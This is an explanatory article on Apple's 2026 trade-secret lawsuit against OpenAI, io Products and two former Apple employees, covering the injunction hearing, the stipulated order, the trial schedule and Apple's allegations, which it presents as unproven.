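# Apple's trade-secret case against OpenAI and the injunction the judge said he was likely to grant

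## The dispute, the parties and the legal terms

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, OpenAI's hardware company io Products, and two former Apple employees in federal court in San Jose, California. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Apple accuses them of taking its secrets about product design, manufacturing and suppliers to help build OpenAI's first consumer devices. OpenAI denies this. On 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against use of the disputed information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

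No court has yet decided whether anyone took anything, so every account of what people did is still one side's allegation. Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*). Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft* reports that OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's secrets through a former employee and of pressuring suppliers that the two companies share. An Apple spokesperson called the countersuit an attempt to distract from Apple's case.

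The timing is awkward for OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public and is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### From partners to rivals

Apple and OpenAI began working together in June 2024, when they announced that ChatGPT would come to the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Apple's headquarters for the announcement. In 2025 the companies were close enough that Elon Musk accused them of illegal collusion, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*.

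By then OpenAI was moving into hardware. Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president, had founded io Products in 2024 with other former Apple executives, including Jony Ive, who used to run design at Apple. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying the company. Apple puts the price at about $6.5 billion, while *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive's io Products firm* (Axios and Herrera, 2026) puts it at $6.4 billion. Apple also says io was OpenAI's dedicated hardware vehicle from the start, a year before the purchase. Apple has a reason to say this, since it makes OpenAI easier to hold responsible for anything io did while nominally independent.

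After the purchase, OpenAI hired scores of Apple engineers. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work there. OpenAI also turned to Apple's established suppliers. It announced a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone, and engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. In November 2025, OpenAI confirmed it had finished its first prototypes. Bloomberg has reported that the first product will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, and that people inside OpenAI regard it as different from anything Apple is about to release.

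Meanwhile, the software partnership faded. In January 2026 Apple turned to Google, whose Gemini models now support Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and other features of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. Apple states in a footnote to the complaint that the ChatGPT contract "is not at issue here" and that the alleged misappropriation has no connection to it. As Apple has framed it, the case concerns hardware and the people who moved between the companies, not what OpenAI may have learned as Apple's software partner.

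Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026, early in its internal investigation, to ask what OpenAI was doing to keep Apple's confidential information out of its business. Apple says OpenAI never replied. In a blog post that August, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wished Apple had raised the issues before suing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the February letter was too general to count as raising the issues.

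### The defendants, the judge and the claims

Apple named two people and three companies as defendants. The more senior of the two is Tang Yew Tan, usually called Tang Tan, who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He spent 24 years at Apple, rising to vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and left in 2024 for io Products. Apple mainly accuses him of using its confidential information to get job candidates to reveal more of it.

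Chang Liu, the first defendant named in *Apple v. Liu*, worked on the iPhone as an electrical engineer for eight years. He left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple accuses him of downloading its files after he left.

The corporate defendants are:

- OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit once called OpenAI, Inc.
- OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter.
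- io Products, LLC.

All three give the same San Francisco address. Apple sued io separately even though OpenAI owns it, and argues that io is OpenAI's "alter ego", a company separate in name only. Apple points out that io's chief executive has been an OpenAI employee since 2023. It also argues that io could set up another shell company and carry on unless the court binds io by name. Ive is not a defendant.

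Davila is a federal district judge in San Jose, best known for presiding over the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. He alone decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction, but Apple has asked for a jury at trial.

Apple brought four claims under federal trade-secret law and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. The contract claims are against Tan and Liu only, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*. They are based on Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement (IPA), the confidentiality contract that Apple requires its employees to sign. The version quoted in the complaint forbids employees to use or disclose Apple's proprietary information without written consent, even after they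 leave. It also forbids them to take documents containing that information. Apple wants damages, the return of its information, and preliminary and permanent injunctions.

### Trade secrets and misappropriation

The federal claims fall under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the 2016 statute that lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The Act covers almost any business, technical or engineering information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration, so usually no official examines it until there is a lawsuit, when the owner must prove that it was a secret.

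Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was wrongly obtained. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, and breaching a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to breach one. Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and independent discovery, so a company may lawfully work out a rival's secret on its own.

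In a hypothetical case, an engineer spends ten years at a bicycle maker and learns, as any good engineer there would, how to design a light frame that does not crack at the welds. She can lawfully move to a rival and design light frames for it, because general skill belongs to the person who has it.

Suppose that on her last evening she also copies a confidential spreadsheet of oven temperatures for hardening the metal, which took the first maker four years of failed batches to find. Copying it without permission is already misappropriation, even if she never opens the file again. If the rival's managers then use it to set their ovens, knowing or having reason to know where the numbers came from, the rival is liable as well. If they instead buy one of the first maker's bicycles, cut it up and work out the temperatures, they have done nothing wrong.

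The case is harder if she takes no file and only remembers the temperatures. Using them for the rival would still breach her duty of secrecy, but the first maker would struggle to prove that she had used them and to distinguish its secret from her own skill.

Much of the dispute is about that boundary. Apple concedes in its complaint that, with so many of its former employees at OpenAI, it is "not surprising" that some of them know confidential information. Apple says the wrong was exploiting that knowledge and taking files and parts. OpenAI replies that Apple is trying to cast "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation".

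### The test for a preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction is a court order that requires or forbids conduct while a case is pending. The judge usually decides on sworn written statements and exhibits, often before either side has seen most of the other's documents, and his conclusions at this stage do not bind the jury later. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, and the losing side can appeal immediately. The plaintiff normally has to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves to have been a mistake.

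Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August. It wants the court to bar OpenAI and the two former employees from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

The test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups had tried to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because of the harm to whales. A plaintiff must show four things:

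1. It is likely to win the case in the end.
2. Without the order it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not make good.
3. The balance of hardships favours it: refusing the order would hurt the plaintiff more than granting it would hurt the defendant.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

The Navy won, largely because the Court gave more weight to military readiness than to the groups' interest in the whales. The Court also tightened the second requirement by ruling that irreparable harm must be likely. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, had required only that it be possible.

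A plaintiff in a trade-secret case can argue that money won't repair all the harm. Damages can cover the bicycle maker's lost sales, but the rival will still know the oven temperatures, and if it publishes them the secret is permanently lost. The harm must also be in the future, because an order does little for the bicycle maker if the rival has already deleted the spreadsheet and never used it.

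Hardship depends mostly on how much the order forbids. An order not to use the spreadsheet would do almost no harm to a rival that has no use for it, but an order to stop selling bicycles could ruin the same rival. The public interest can favor either side, since the public gains both from protecting costly research and from letting engineers change jobs.

The Ninth Circuit also applies a more flexible version of the test, which it upheld after *Winter* in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). Under this version, a plaintiff who cannot yet show likely success may still get an injunction by raising "serious questions" on the merits, if the hardships tip sharply in its favor. "Serious questions" means roughly that the plaintiff has a substantial case that deserves fuller investigation, even though the judge cannot say who will win. The plaintiff must also show that irreparable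 harm is likely and that an injunction is in the public interest.

This version could matter to Apple, which says it has "virtually no visibility" into what happens inside OpenAI and so has had to build its case mainly from its own laptops and server logs. It also lets a judge grant an injunction without predicting the verdict. Davila's remark in October was about the order, so we can't infer from it who he thinks would win at trial.

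An early order can still matter a lot, because cases like this often end before a verdict. Apple sued the chip startup Rivos in 2022 over departing engineers and settled in 2024. Waymo, the self-driving car company, settled a similar suit against Uber in 2018.

### Filings and hearings so far

Apple's request for the injunction and OpenAI's motion to dismiss were pending at the same time. A defendant files a motion to dismiss to ask the court to end a case because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. OpenAI withdrew its motion on the day it countersued and gave no reason.

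Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and give sworn testimony, is under way. A court order made part of it "expedited", or earlier than usual, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. A later order also covered OpenAI's recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, which specialists can examine without altering the original.

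TecStudio's *Juiz marca para julho de 2027 julgamento do processo da Apple* (2026) had reported the July 2027 trial date by the evening of 28 October, California time. Apple has since alleged in a court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, according to Dent's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2026 | Apple files its complaint | Apple |
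| 3 August | Apple asks for a preliminary injunction | Claims Journal |
| 5 August | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the case | Axios |
| 19 August | Apple answers that discovery will settle OpenAI's objections | Axios |
| 31 August | OpenAI opposes the injunction; Apple alleges that OpenAI is destroying evidence | Axios |
| 13 October | Davila orders OpenAI to hand over some documents early | Claims Journal |
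| 14 October | OpenAI alleges that an employee who returned to Apple took its files; Apple says it found no evidence of this | Claims Journal |
| 14 October | Davila holds the injunction hearing, which Axios had expected on 1 October | Claims Journal |
| 14 October | OpenAI agrees not to use the disputed secrets | Levytam |
| By 28 October | The court orders further discovery from OpenAI | AppleInsider |
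| By 28 October | Davila sets the trial for 19 July 2027 | TecStudio |
| 27 November | OpenAI files counterclaims and withdraws its motion to dismiss | Gulf News |
| By 1 December | Apple alleges the theft of 481 trade secrets | Dent |

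## What the judge said on 14 October 2026 and what followed

On 16 October, two days after saying he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, Davila instead approved a stipulation between Apple and all the defendants, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). A stipulation is an agreement that the parties file with the court, and it becomes a binding order once the judge signs it. The defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information. Davila then declared Apple's motion for an injunction moot, meaning there was nothing left for him to decide.

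OpenAI's motion to dismiss ended without a ruling too, because OpenAI withdrew it on 27 November. So neither side has won its motion.

### The hearing

Both motions were on the agenda when the parties met in San Jose, Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026) reported that morning. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that Apple had neither shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret" nor plausibly alleged that any defendant had misappropriated one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Apple had replied in August, in a 32-page brief seen by MacRumors (2026), that these were factual disputes that should wait until after discovery.

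The day before the hearing, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents early and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", Law360 reported. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI alleged that an employee who returned to Apple had taken OpenAI's files. It asked Davila for time to investigate and for permission to file counterclaims if the investigation supported the allegation.

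The fullest account of the hearing is a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal reprinted. It quotes Davila as saying he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction but gives no reasons, so we don't know which parts of the four-part test he thought Apple had met, or whether he was using the stricter or the more flexible version. The injunction would have been his first substantive ruling in the case.

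Davila was less receptive to Apple's request for a forensic inspection of all devices and repositories (shared stores of files) that contained its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". Each of the 400 or more former Apple employees at OpenAI may have a laptop, a phone and several online accounts, and OpenAI would have had to search all of these to find out which ones the request covered.

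Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit its inspections to a small number of the employees who had left for OpenAI. He told Davila that OpenAI has "a few bad apples", not 400, and that it knows who they are.

This concession was sensible for the inspection but is a little awkward for the rest of Apple's case. Apple is suing OpenAI as a company, and OpenAI can more easily describe the people who took anything as rogue employees if there were only a few of them. Desmarais may have had that in mind when he added that OpenAI knows who they are, since OpenAI's liability depends partly on what it knew.

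### Who the injunction would have covered

Bloomberg wrote in the opening sentence of its report that the proposed injunction would bar former Apple employees now at OpenAI from using the information, but further down it wrote that the injunction would require OpenAI itself to stop using the secrets. Apple's motion in August named OpenAI and the two former employees it is suing, Liu and Tan.

The difference could matter if, for example, a former Apple engineer saved an Apple test report in a shared OpenAI folder and a colleague who had never worked at Apple used it to fix a prototype. An order that covered only former Apple employees would not clearly cover the colleague. An order against OpenAI would, because under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure an injunction against a company also binds any of its officers, agents and employees who know about it. Under the same rule, an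 order against a few employees binds their employer only if the employer knows about the order and acts together with them to break it.

The two descriptions probably both refer loosely to the same request. A company can use a secret only through people, and most of the people at OpenAI who could know Apple's secrets used to work for Apple. Either way, the stipulation settled the matter, because Liu, Tan, io Products and both OpenAI entities signed it.

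### What a remark from the bench is worth

A judge who says at a hearing that he is "highly likely" to grant a motion is telling the lawyers which way he is leaning. The losing side then has a chance to change his mind, and both sides learn which points still need argument. The remark isn't an order, and until the judge issues one, nobody has to do anything differently, nobody can be in contempt, and there is nothing to appeal.

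The written ruling may also differ from the remark. Rule 65 requires a judge who grants an injunction to give his reasons and describe in reasonable detail what he is forbidding. Rule 52 requires him to set out the facts he found and his legal conclusions. The plaintiff must make "a clear showing" that it is entitled to the injunction. Another San Jose judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted that requirement from *Winter* in *Juries.ai, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025).

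Writing all this down can expose problems that are easy to overlook in court. For example, Davila would have had to define the information OpenAI could not use, and one of OpenAI's main complaints is that Apple has never properly identified it. He might have issued a much narrower order than Apple wanted, or none.

OpenAI had benefited from a similar remark eight months earlier, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was also suing it over trade secrets and departing employees. *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reported that a California federal judge said she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion to dismiss that suit "in full". Judge Rita Lin dismissed it about three weeks later but allowed xAI to amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The remark correctly indicated that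 OpenAI would win, but not that xAI would get another chance. This is only one case, but it seems reasonable to read Davila's remark the same way. Apple would probably have got an injunction, but we can't say what would have been in it.

AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Davila's remark by volunteering not to use the disputed information, and interprets this as an attempt to limit the damage. That seems plausible, because a party that expects to lose can often get better terms by agreeing to restrictions than by waiting for the judge to impose them.

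### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI promised during the hearing not to use the alleged trade secrets while the case continues, according to *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg. Levytam reported the same day that OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. Those employees are about one in thirty of the former Apple employees at OpenAI, which fits Desmarais's offer to inspect only a few.

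The parties signed the written version on 15 October. The Dispute Index, which cites the order by its docket number (188), gives these terms:

- The defendants will not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade secret information.
- They will preserve relevant evidence.
- They will submit forensic images of their employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, so that Apple's expert can inspect them. The time limit is 14 days, which would have run out on 30 October if it started with the order.

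The first term covers more than trade secrets. For example, a list of which Apple engineer deals with which supplier might be confidential but not valuable enough to count as a trade secret. OpenAI's agreement would cover that list too, so Apple could allege a breach without first proving that the list is a trade secret.

Apple had also asked Davila to bar the defendants from *acquiring* its information, but The Dispute Index does not list this among the terms. Its summary may have left the word out. If the stipulation itself omits it, the gap could matter for job interviews, where Apple says Tan got candidates to reveal its secrets. An interviewer who hears a secret has acquired it, but lawyers could dispute whether he has also "accessed" it.

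Levytam's report gives 14 as the number of employees, while the Dispute Index gives 14 as the number of days. The repetition is slightly suspicious, but both numbers may well be right, because Levytam's report came out the day before the parties signed and so can't be a misreading of the signed document. The Dispute Index gives no number of employees. It describes the third term as covering devices and accounts that hold Apple information, so the inspection might extend beyond 14 employees if Apple's files turned up on someone else's device or account. That would bring it closer to the request that Davila had called a "huge ask", although it would still leave out OpenAI's shared repositories unless they count as employees' accounts.

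AppleInsider's headline also described the secrets as ones OpenAI "seemingly admits it has". This reads too much into the promise. Defendants often agree not to do things they deny having done, and a defendant gives up very little by promising not to use something it doesn't have. OpenAI told the court in an October filing that it has "no need or desire" for Apple's trade secrets.

The inspection is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI's employees have Apple material, since there would be little point in copying their devices if everyone were sure the devices held none. Even so, we can't tell from an agreement to inspect them what the expert will find. An old Apple file on an engineer's laptop wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had used it to design a product.

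### How the stipulation differs from an injunction

The stipulation probably has most of the day-to-day effect an injunction would have had. The biggest difference is that Davila has made no findings. To grant the injunction over OpenAI's objections, he would have had to conclude that Apple had met the legal standard for one. Apple could have quoted that conclusion in settlement talks, and OpenAI would have had to explain it to investors. The Dispute Index notes that the stipulation does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets.

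Apple also avoided some risk, because Davila might have found part of its evidence weak and explained why in writing. The stipulation also meant that Apple did not have to win an argument about preserving evidence. In *OOO Brunswick Rail Mgmt. v. Sultanov* (2017), Davila repeated the rule that a party seeking stricter preservation requirements must make "some showing of a significant concern" that relevant evidence will be destroyed. The plaintiffs in that case had asked for a preservation order and an injunction, among other things, and he granted only part of their request. Apple might well have met the standard, since Davila had called its concerns "well-taken" shortly before the stipulation.

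The stipulation can be enforced in much the same way as an injunction. Because Davila signed it, he can hold a defendant in contempt for breaking it and impose fines. Apple would have had much less to rely on if OpenAI had made its promise only in a press release.

Contempt is hard to prove, though. Apple would need clear and convincing evidence of a breach, a higher standard than in ordinary civil claims, and would have to show that the order clearly prohibited what the defendant did. "Apple's confidential information" is a broad phrase, and the two sides disagree about where such information ends and an engineer's general skill begins. A contested injunction might have been easier to enforce on this point, because Davila would have had to spell out what it covered.

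An agreed order differs more from a contested injunction in the right to appeal. OpenAI could have appealed a contested injunction straight to the Ninth Circuit, but a party generally can't appeal an order it has agreed to, so OpenAI gave up that option. Apple gave up the chance to appeal a decision by Davila to refuse the injunction or grant too little.

Both sides can still go back to Davila. If the forensic images show that someone at OpenAI is using Apple's files, Apple could ask him to enforce the stipulation. It could also file a new motion for an injunction, unless it agreed not to.

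Apple seems to have gained more from the exchange than OpenAI. Within two days of the hearing, it had an enforceable ban on the use of its information and an inspection that Davila had been reluctant to order in full. In return, OpenAI mainly avoided a written opinion against it, which may matter a lot to a company about to go public.

### The motion to dismiss

Bloomberg reported no comment from Davila at the hearing on whether he would dismiss the case. But his remark about the injunction was a bad sign for OpenAI's motion to dismiss, because a judge who thinks the evidence is good enough for an injunction will rarely find the same claim legally inadequate as written in the complaint. He could still have dismissed other claims, such as those for breach of contract, or dropped some of the defendants.

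OpenAI may have withdrawn the motion because it expected to lose. A more mundane explanation is that it filed its counterclaims on the same day. A defendant normally includes counterclaims in its answer to the complaint, and it makes little sense to answer a complaint while asking the judge to throw it out.

OpenAI concedes nothing by withdrawing the motion and can still argue that Apple has no protectable secret or can't show misappropriation. It could argue this at trial or earlier, in a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. By then both sides will have seen far more of each other's documents, so Davila would be ruling on evidence, not just the wording of Apple's complaint.

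### The schedule to trial

The stipulation did not slow the case down. Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple further information in late October, as AppleInsider reported. At the 14 October hearing he had also told the parties to propose a schedule by 23 October, working toward a tentative trial date of 19 July 2027. He made that date official on 28 October, according to Mendes (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*. TecStudio lists the main deadlines before it:

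| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Both sides finish handing over documents |
| 12 March | Discovery of facts ends |
| 31 March | Both sides name their expert witnesses |
| 1 June | The lead lawyers meet to discuss a settlement and narrow the issues for trial |
| 19 July, 9 a.m. | Trial begins |

The meeting on 1 June is compulsory, but TecStudio points out that it is a routine step in federal civil cases and not a sign that the companies are close to settling.

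A July trial would come only a year after Apple sued, while federal civil cases that reach trial usually take more than two years. A fast trial makes it less important to Apple that it has a stipulation instead of an injunction, because the temporary arrangement has to hold for only about nine months before trial.

The date could slip. OpenAI filed its counterclaims a month after Davila set the schedule, which left 15 weeks to investigate a second set of accusations before fact discovery ends. In the most recent filing reported in the press by 1 December, Apple alleged that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, which also gives the experts a lot to review. Either company could reasonably ask for more time, though neither is known to have done so.

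## Apple's case: what it says was taken, and how

When it sued, Apple said in a fairly cautious public statement that "significant evidence" suggested "individuals employed by OpenAI" had wrongfully taken its confidential information (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

Apple alleges in its complaint that OpenAI itself has been stealing secrets "at every level", from technical staff up to the chief hardware officer, and calls OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core". Three days after Apple sued, Forlini (2026) noted in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* that Apple supports its detailed allegations against Chang Liu and Tang Tan with messages, but that its allegations against OpenAI as a whole are broader.

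Apple says OpenAI took shortcuts because building a consumer device proved harder and slower than expected and it came under pressure to deliver one. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said io Products had little beyond concepts and early prototypes when OpenAI bought it. That fits Apple's account but doesn't prove it, since many startups are in that position and don't steal anything.

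Apple's evidence for the complaint comes mainly from its own laptops and server logs. Where it lacks direct evidence, it sometimes alleges a fact "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes something without knowing it first-hand. Federal rules allow this if the plaintiff's lawyers expect discovery to produce the evidence.

In July, Apple called its findings "the tip of the iceberg". It repeated the phrase on 30 November, by which time its list of secrets had grown to 481, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026).

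### The five categories of secrets

Apple sorts its secrets into five categories, which together cover most of what it takes to design, make and test a device:

- Hardware engineering and product design. One example is Apple's data on how to stop the electronics inside a device from interfering with each other's signals.
- Manufacturing design and processes. Apple often designs the specialised machines in its suppliers' factories, and it counts those designs as secrets, along with its metal alloys and finishes.
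- Component technologies. These include the specifications that Apple gives to the outside companies that help it develop batteries, displays and power-management chips.
- Testing and development methods. Apple's engineers write failure analyses, for example, which record what went wrong with a part and how they fixed it.
- Supply chain and business operations. An example is how Apple chooses its suppliers and divides its orders among them.

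The fourth category includes what lawyers call negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work. Suppose Apple spent six months finding out that a promising glue fails in hot weather. An engineer who knows this can save a new employer the same six months by suggesting a different glue. Such use is very hard to detect because nothing in the finished product would reveal it.

The fifth category is the broadest. It includes which employees work on which projects, information Apple says a competitor could use to decide whom to recruit. Apple also claims that its knowledge of how to make its suppliers, vendors and internal teams work together is a secret "in its own right." Tan spent 24 years at Apple, so he would know a lot of this from memory, and it would be hard to separate from his general skill as a manager.

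The complaint describes categories of secrets and gives examples, but doesn't list each secret. Apple served its first list, of 104 secrets, on 3 August, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026).

### Liu and the downloaded files

Apple's most specific evidence is against Liu. It says he kept at least one work laptop when he left in January. It also says he didn't respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly told a colleague who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use that computer to look up confidential information and discuss it with her that evening. It says that within weeks he had also used her work computer, which was connected to Apple's network.

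Around 9 February, Liu allegedly discovered that he could still open Apple's shared engineering files. Apple blames a flaw in how its systems checked users' identities, which it says it didn't know about at the time and has since fixed. Liu told the colleague about it in a message that began "LOL" and ended "so funny", and she replied, "I'm ready."

Over the next several weeks, while he was developing hardware for OpenAI, Liu allegedly downloaded dozens of files, many of them labelled confidential. One was a compilation of technical files more than a thousand pages long. Another was a presentation about making and testing the main circuit boards in Apple's devices. It explained how to interpret the test data and which equipment could diagnose which problems. A company building its first device could use this information.

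Apple cites messages and server logs as evidence for this. The messages, which it found on work laptops, suggest that Liu knew he wasn't supposed to have access. Apple also says that the few other people affected by the flaw do not appear to have taken anything. If that is right, Liu will find it harder to argue that the downloads were an accident that could have happened to anyone.

Apple also alleges that Liu used the files at OpenAI, but its evidence for this is much weaker. It doesn't identify any OpenAI design or document that contains material from the files, and it writes that only OpenAI and Liu know all the ways they have exploited them. This gap matters more for the claim against OpenAI than for the claim against Liu. Improperly acquiring a trade secret is already misappropriation, but OpenAI did not necessarily know what Liu had on his laptop.

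Apple also alleges that the colleague kept Liu informed for months about its active projects and choice of vendors. In return, he allegedly helped her get a job at OpenAI. He told her which confidential material to study before her interview and how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team". He also suggested that they switch to LINE, a messaging app that Apple couldn't monitor. She left for OpenAI in April, and Apple has not sued her.

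Apple makes one of these allegations partly on information and belief. It has a message in which Liu mentioned downloading "some info" for the colleague to review, but it infers that he got the material through his unauthorised access to Apple's network.

OpenAI's main answer is that former colleagues asked Liu for help after he left. According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that this is an innocent explanation for conduct Apple never alleged. Both accounts could be true, since Liu could have helped some colleagues find files they needed for work and also taken other files for himself.

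### The job interviews

Apple accuses Tan of using secrets he already knew to get new ones. It says he mentioned internal code names when he interviewed Apple employees for jobs at OpenAI, and once asked, "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced Apple product. An outsider wouldn't normally know the code name, so a candidate who heard it might assume Tan already knew about the project and speak more freely.

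In Apple's most specific example, a candidate began taking screenshots and downloading files about a highly confidential project in the hours before an interview with Tan. Tan then allegedly asked about the same project. Apple calls this "an established pattern".

Apple could check the downloads on its own systems, but it had no one at the interview and doesn't say how it knows what Tan asked. For another interview, it relies on a message in which Liu told his colleague that a candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a top-secret product. Liu's account was secondhand, so Apple would want testimony from the candidate before trial.

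The requests for physical parts are better documented. According to a message on an Apple work device, Tan told one employee to "bring some parts" she had worked on, such as batteries and circuit boards, and said it might be good to show them to other interviewers. Apple says OpenAI's interviewers also asked for "actual parts", including housings and back glass in different colours, to use as "props" in "show and tell" sessions. One candidate wrote that he was surprised people had brought parts, because he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

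Apple isn't entirely consistent about who asked for "actual parts". Its introduction attributes the request to Tan, but its detailed allegations attribute the same words to OpenAI's interviewers in general. Tan was one of the interviewers, so both may be true. The difference could still matter to him, because Apple is also suing him personally.

Apple says OpenAI also gave candidates written instructions. OpenAI told them to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" slide presentation and bring "CAD/design artifacts" (CAD is the software engineers use to draw parts) and prototypes from their recent work. It also wanted them to discuss how they had selected components and dealt with vendors. Apple argues that nobody could answer in that much detail without revealing its secrets.

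This is probably the most damaging part of the case for OpenAI as a company, because the instructions were for its own hiring process and its chief hardware officer took part. Tan had also signed Apple's confidentiality agreement and must have known roughly what an Apple employee could show to a competitor.

But whether candidates revealed any secrets depends on which parts they brought. Anyone can buy an iPhone and remove the battery, so a battery from a phone already on sale may reveal nothing secret, but one from an unreleased phone could. Gurman describes the parts as unreleased, but the requests Apple quotes don't specify this. Apple also doesn't identify any secret part that a candidate handed over.

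Apple also says it has seen no evidence that OpenAI tried to prevent candidates from revealing confidential information. This is weak evidence, because Apple could see little of what happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI says Tan has always made clear to his team that they must not use other companies' confidential information. If he put this in writing to candidates, OpenAI should be able to produce the messages.

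Apple also says that in the months before Tan left, he met with OpenAI or its collaborators and discussed meetings with a key Apple supplier, and that he began emailing himself information about suppliers. Since July it has added the more serious allegation that he copied his work laptop onto a personal computer; the defendants attribute the copying to accidental iCloud syncing (凤凰网, *苹果升级对OpenAI的诉讼，指控前高管唐坦离职前拷贝了数万份机密文件*, 2026).

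### The suppliers

Apple's clearest allegation that OpenAI put a secret to use concerns metal finishing, the treatment that gives the outside of a device its look and feel. Apple says it spent many years developing its multi-step techniques. An outside partner does some of this work under a contract that bars it from doing the same confidential work for other companies or using certain facilities for anyone but Apple.

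Apple alleges that OpenAI, directly or through io, got this partner to carry out the secret process for OpenAI's benefit. It says Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions, and that OpenAI and its associates misled the partner into believing Apple had given permission.

The alleged deception matters legally because misrepresentation counts as an improper means under the DTSA. If Apple can prove it, OpenAI couldn't easily argue that it merely hired a contractor and let the contractor choose the process. OpenAI would also find it hard to blame a junior engineer acting alone, since someone must have arranged the work with the partner.

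However, Apple gives very little evidence for this. It quotes no messages and doesn't name the partner, the person who misled it, the date or the product. It also doesn't explain how it found out. The most likely source is the partner, which would have a strong reason to say it was misled, because otherwise it would have knowingly broken its contract with Apple. Apple may have left out the details to protect a business relationship or the secret itself. The allegation is serious, but outsiders can't check it until Apple supplies those details.

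Apple describes a second approach, to a supplier that works with it in areas including power and batteries. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal terminology to ask about specific confidential components, and that only insiders would have known to ask these questions. This allegation is weaker because Apple doesn't say the supplier answered.

Many of Apple's suppliers are overseas, and US law doesn't usually apply to what people do in other countries. Congress made an exception in the DTSA for when the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or when an act in the United States furthered the misappropriation. Apple therefore stresses that OpenAI is an American company and that Liu and Tan both live in California.

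### Leaving Apple without scrutiny

Apple says OpenAI also taught new hires how to leave without attracting attention. Its main evidence is an internal Apple document for managers, marked "Need to Know", which describes the security checks Apple carries out when an employee leaves. Apple says Tan kept or obtained a copy after he left, and that he and his colleagues shared it with recruits who had not yet resigned. People at OpenAI allegedly called it "a checklist that Tang put together".

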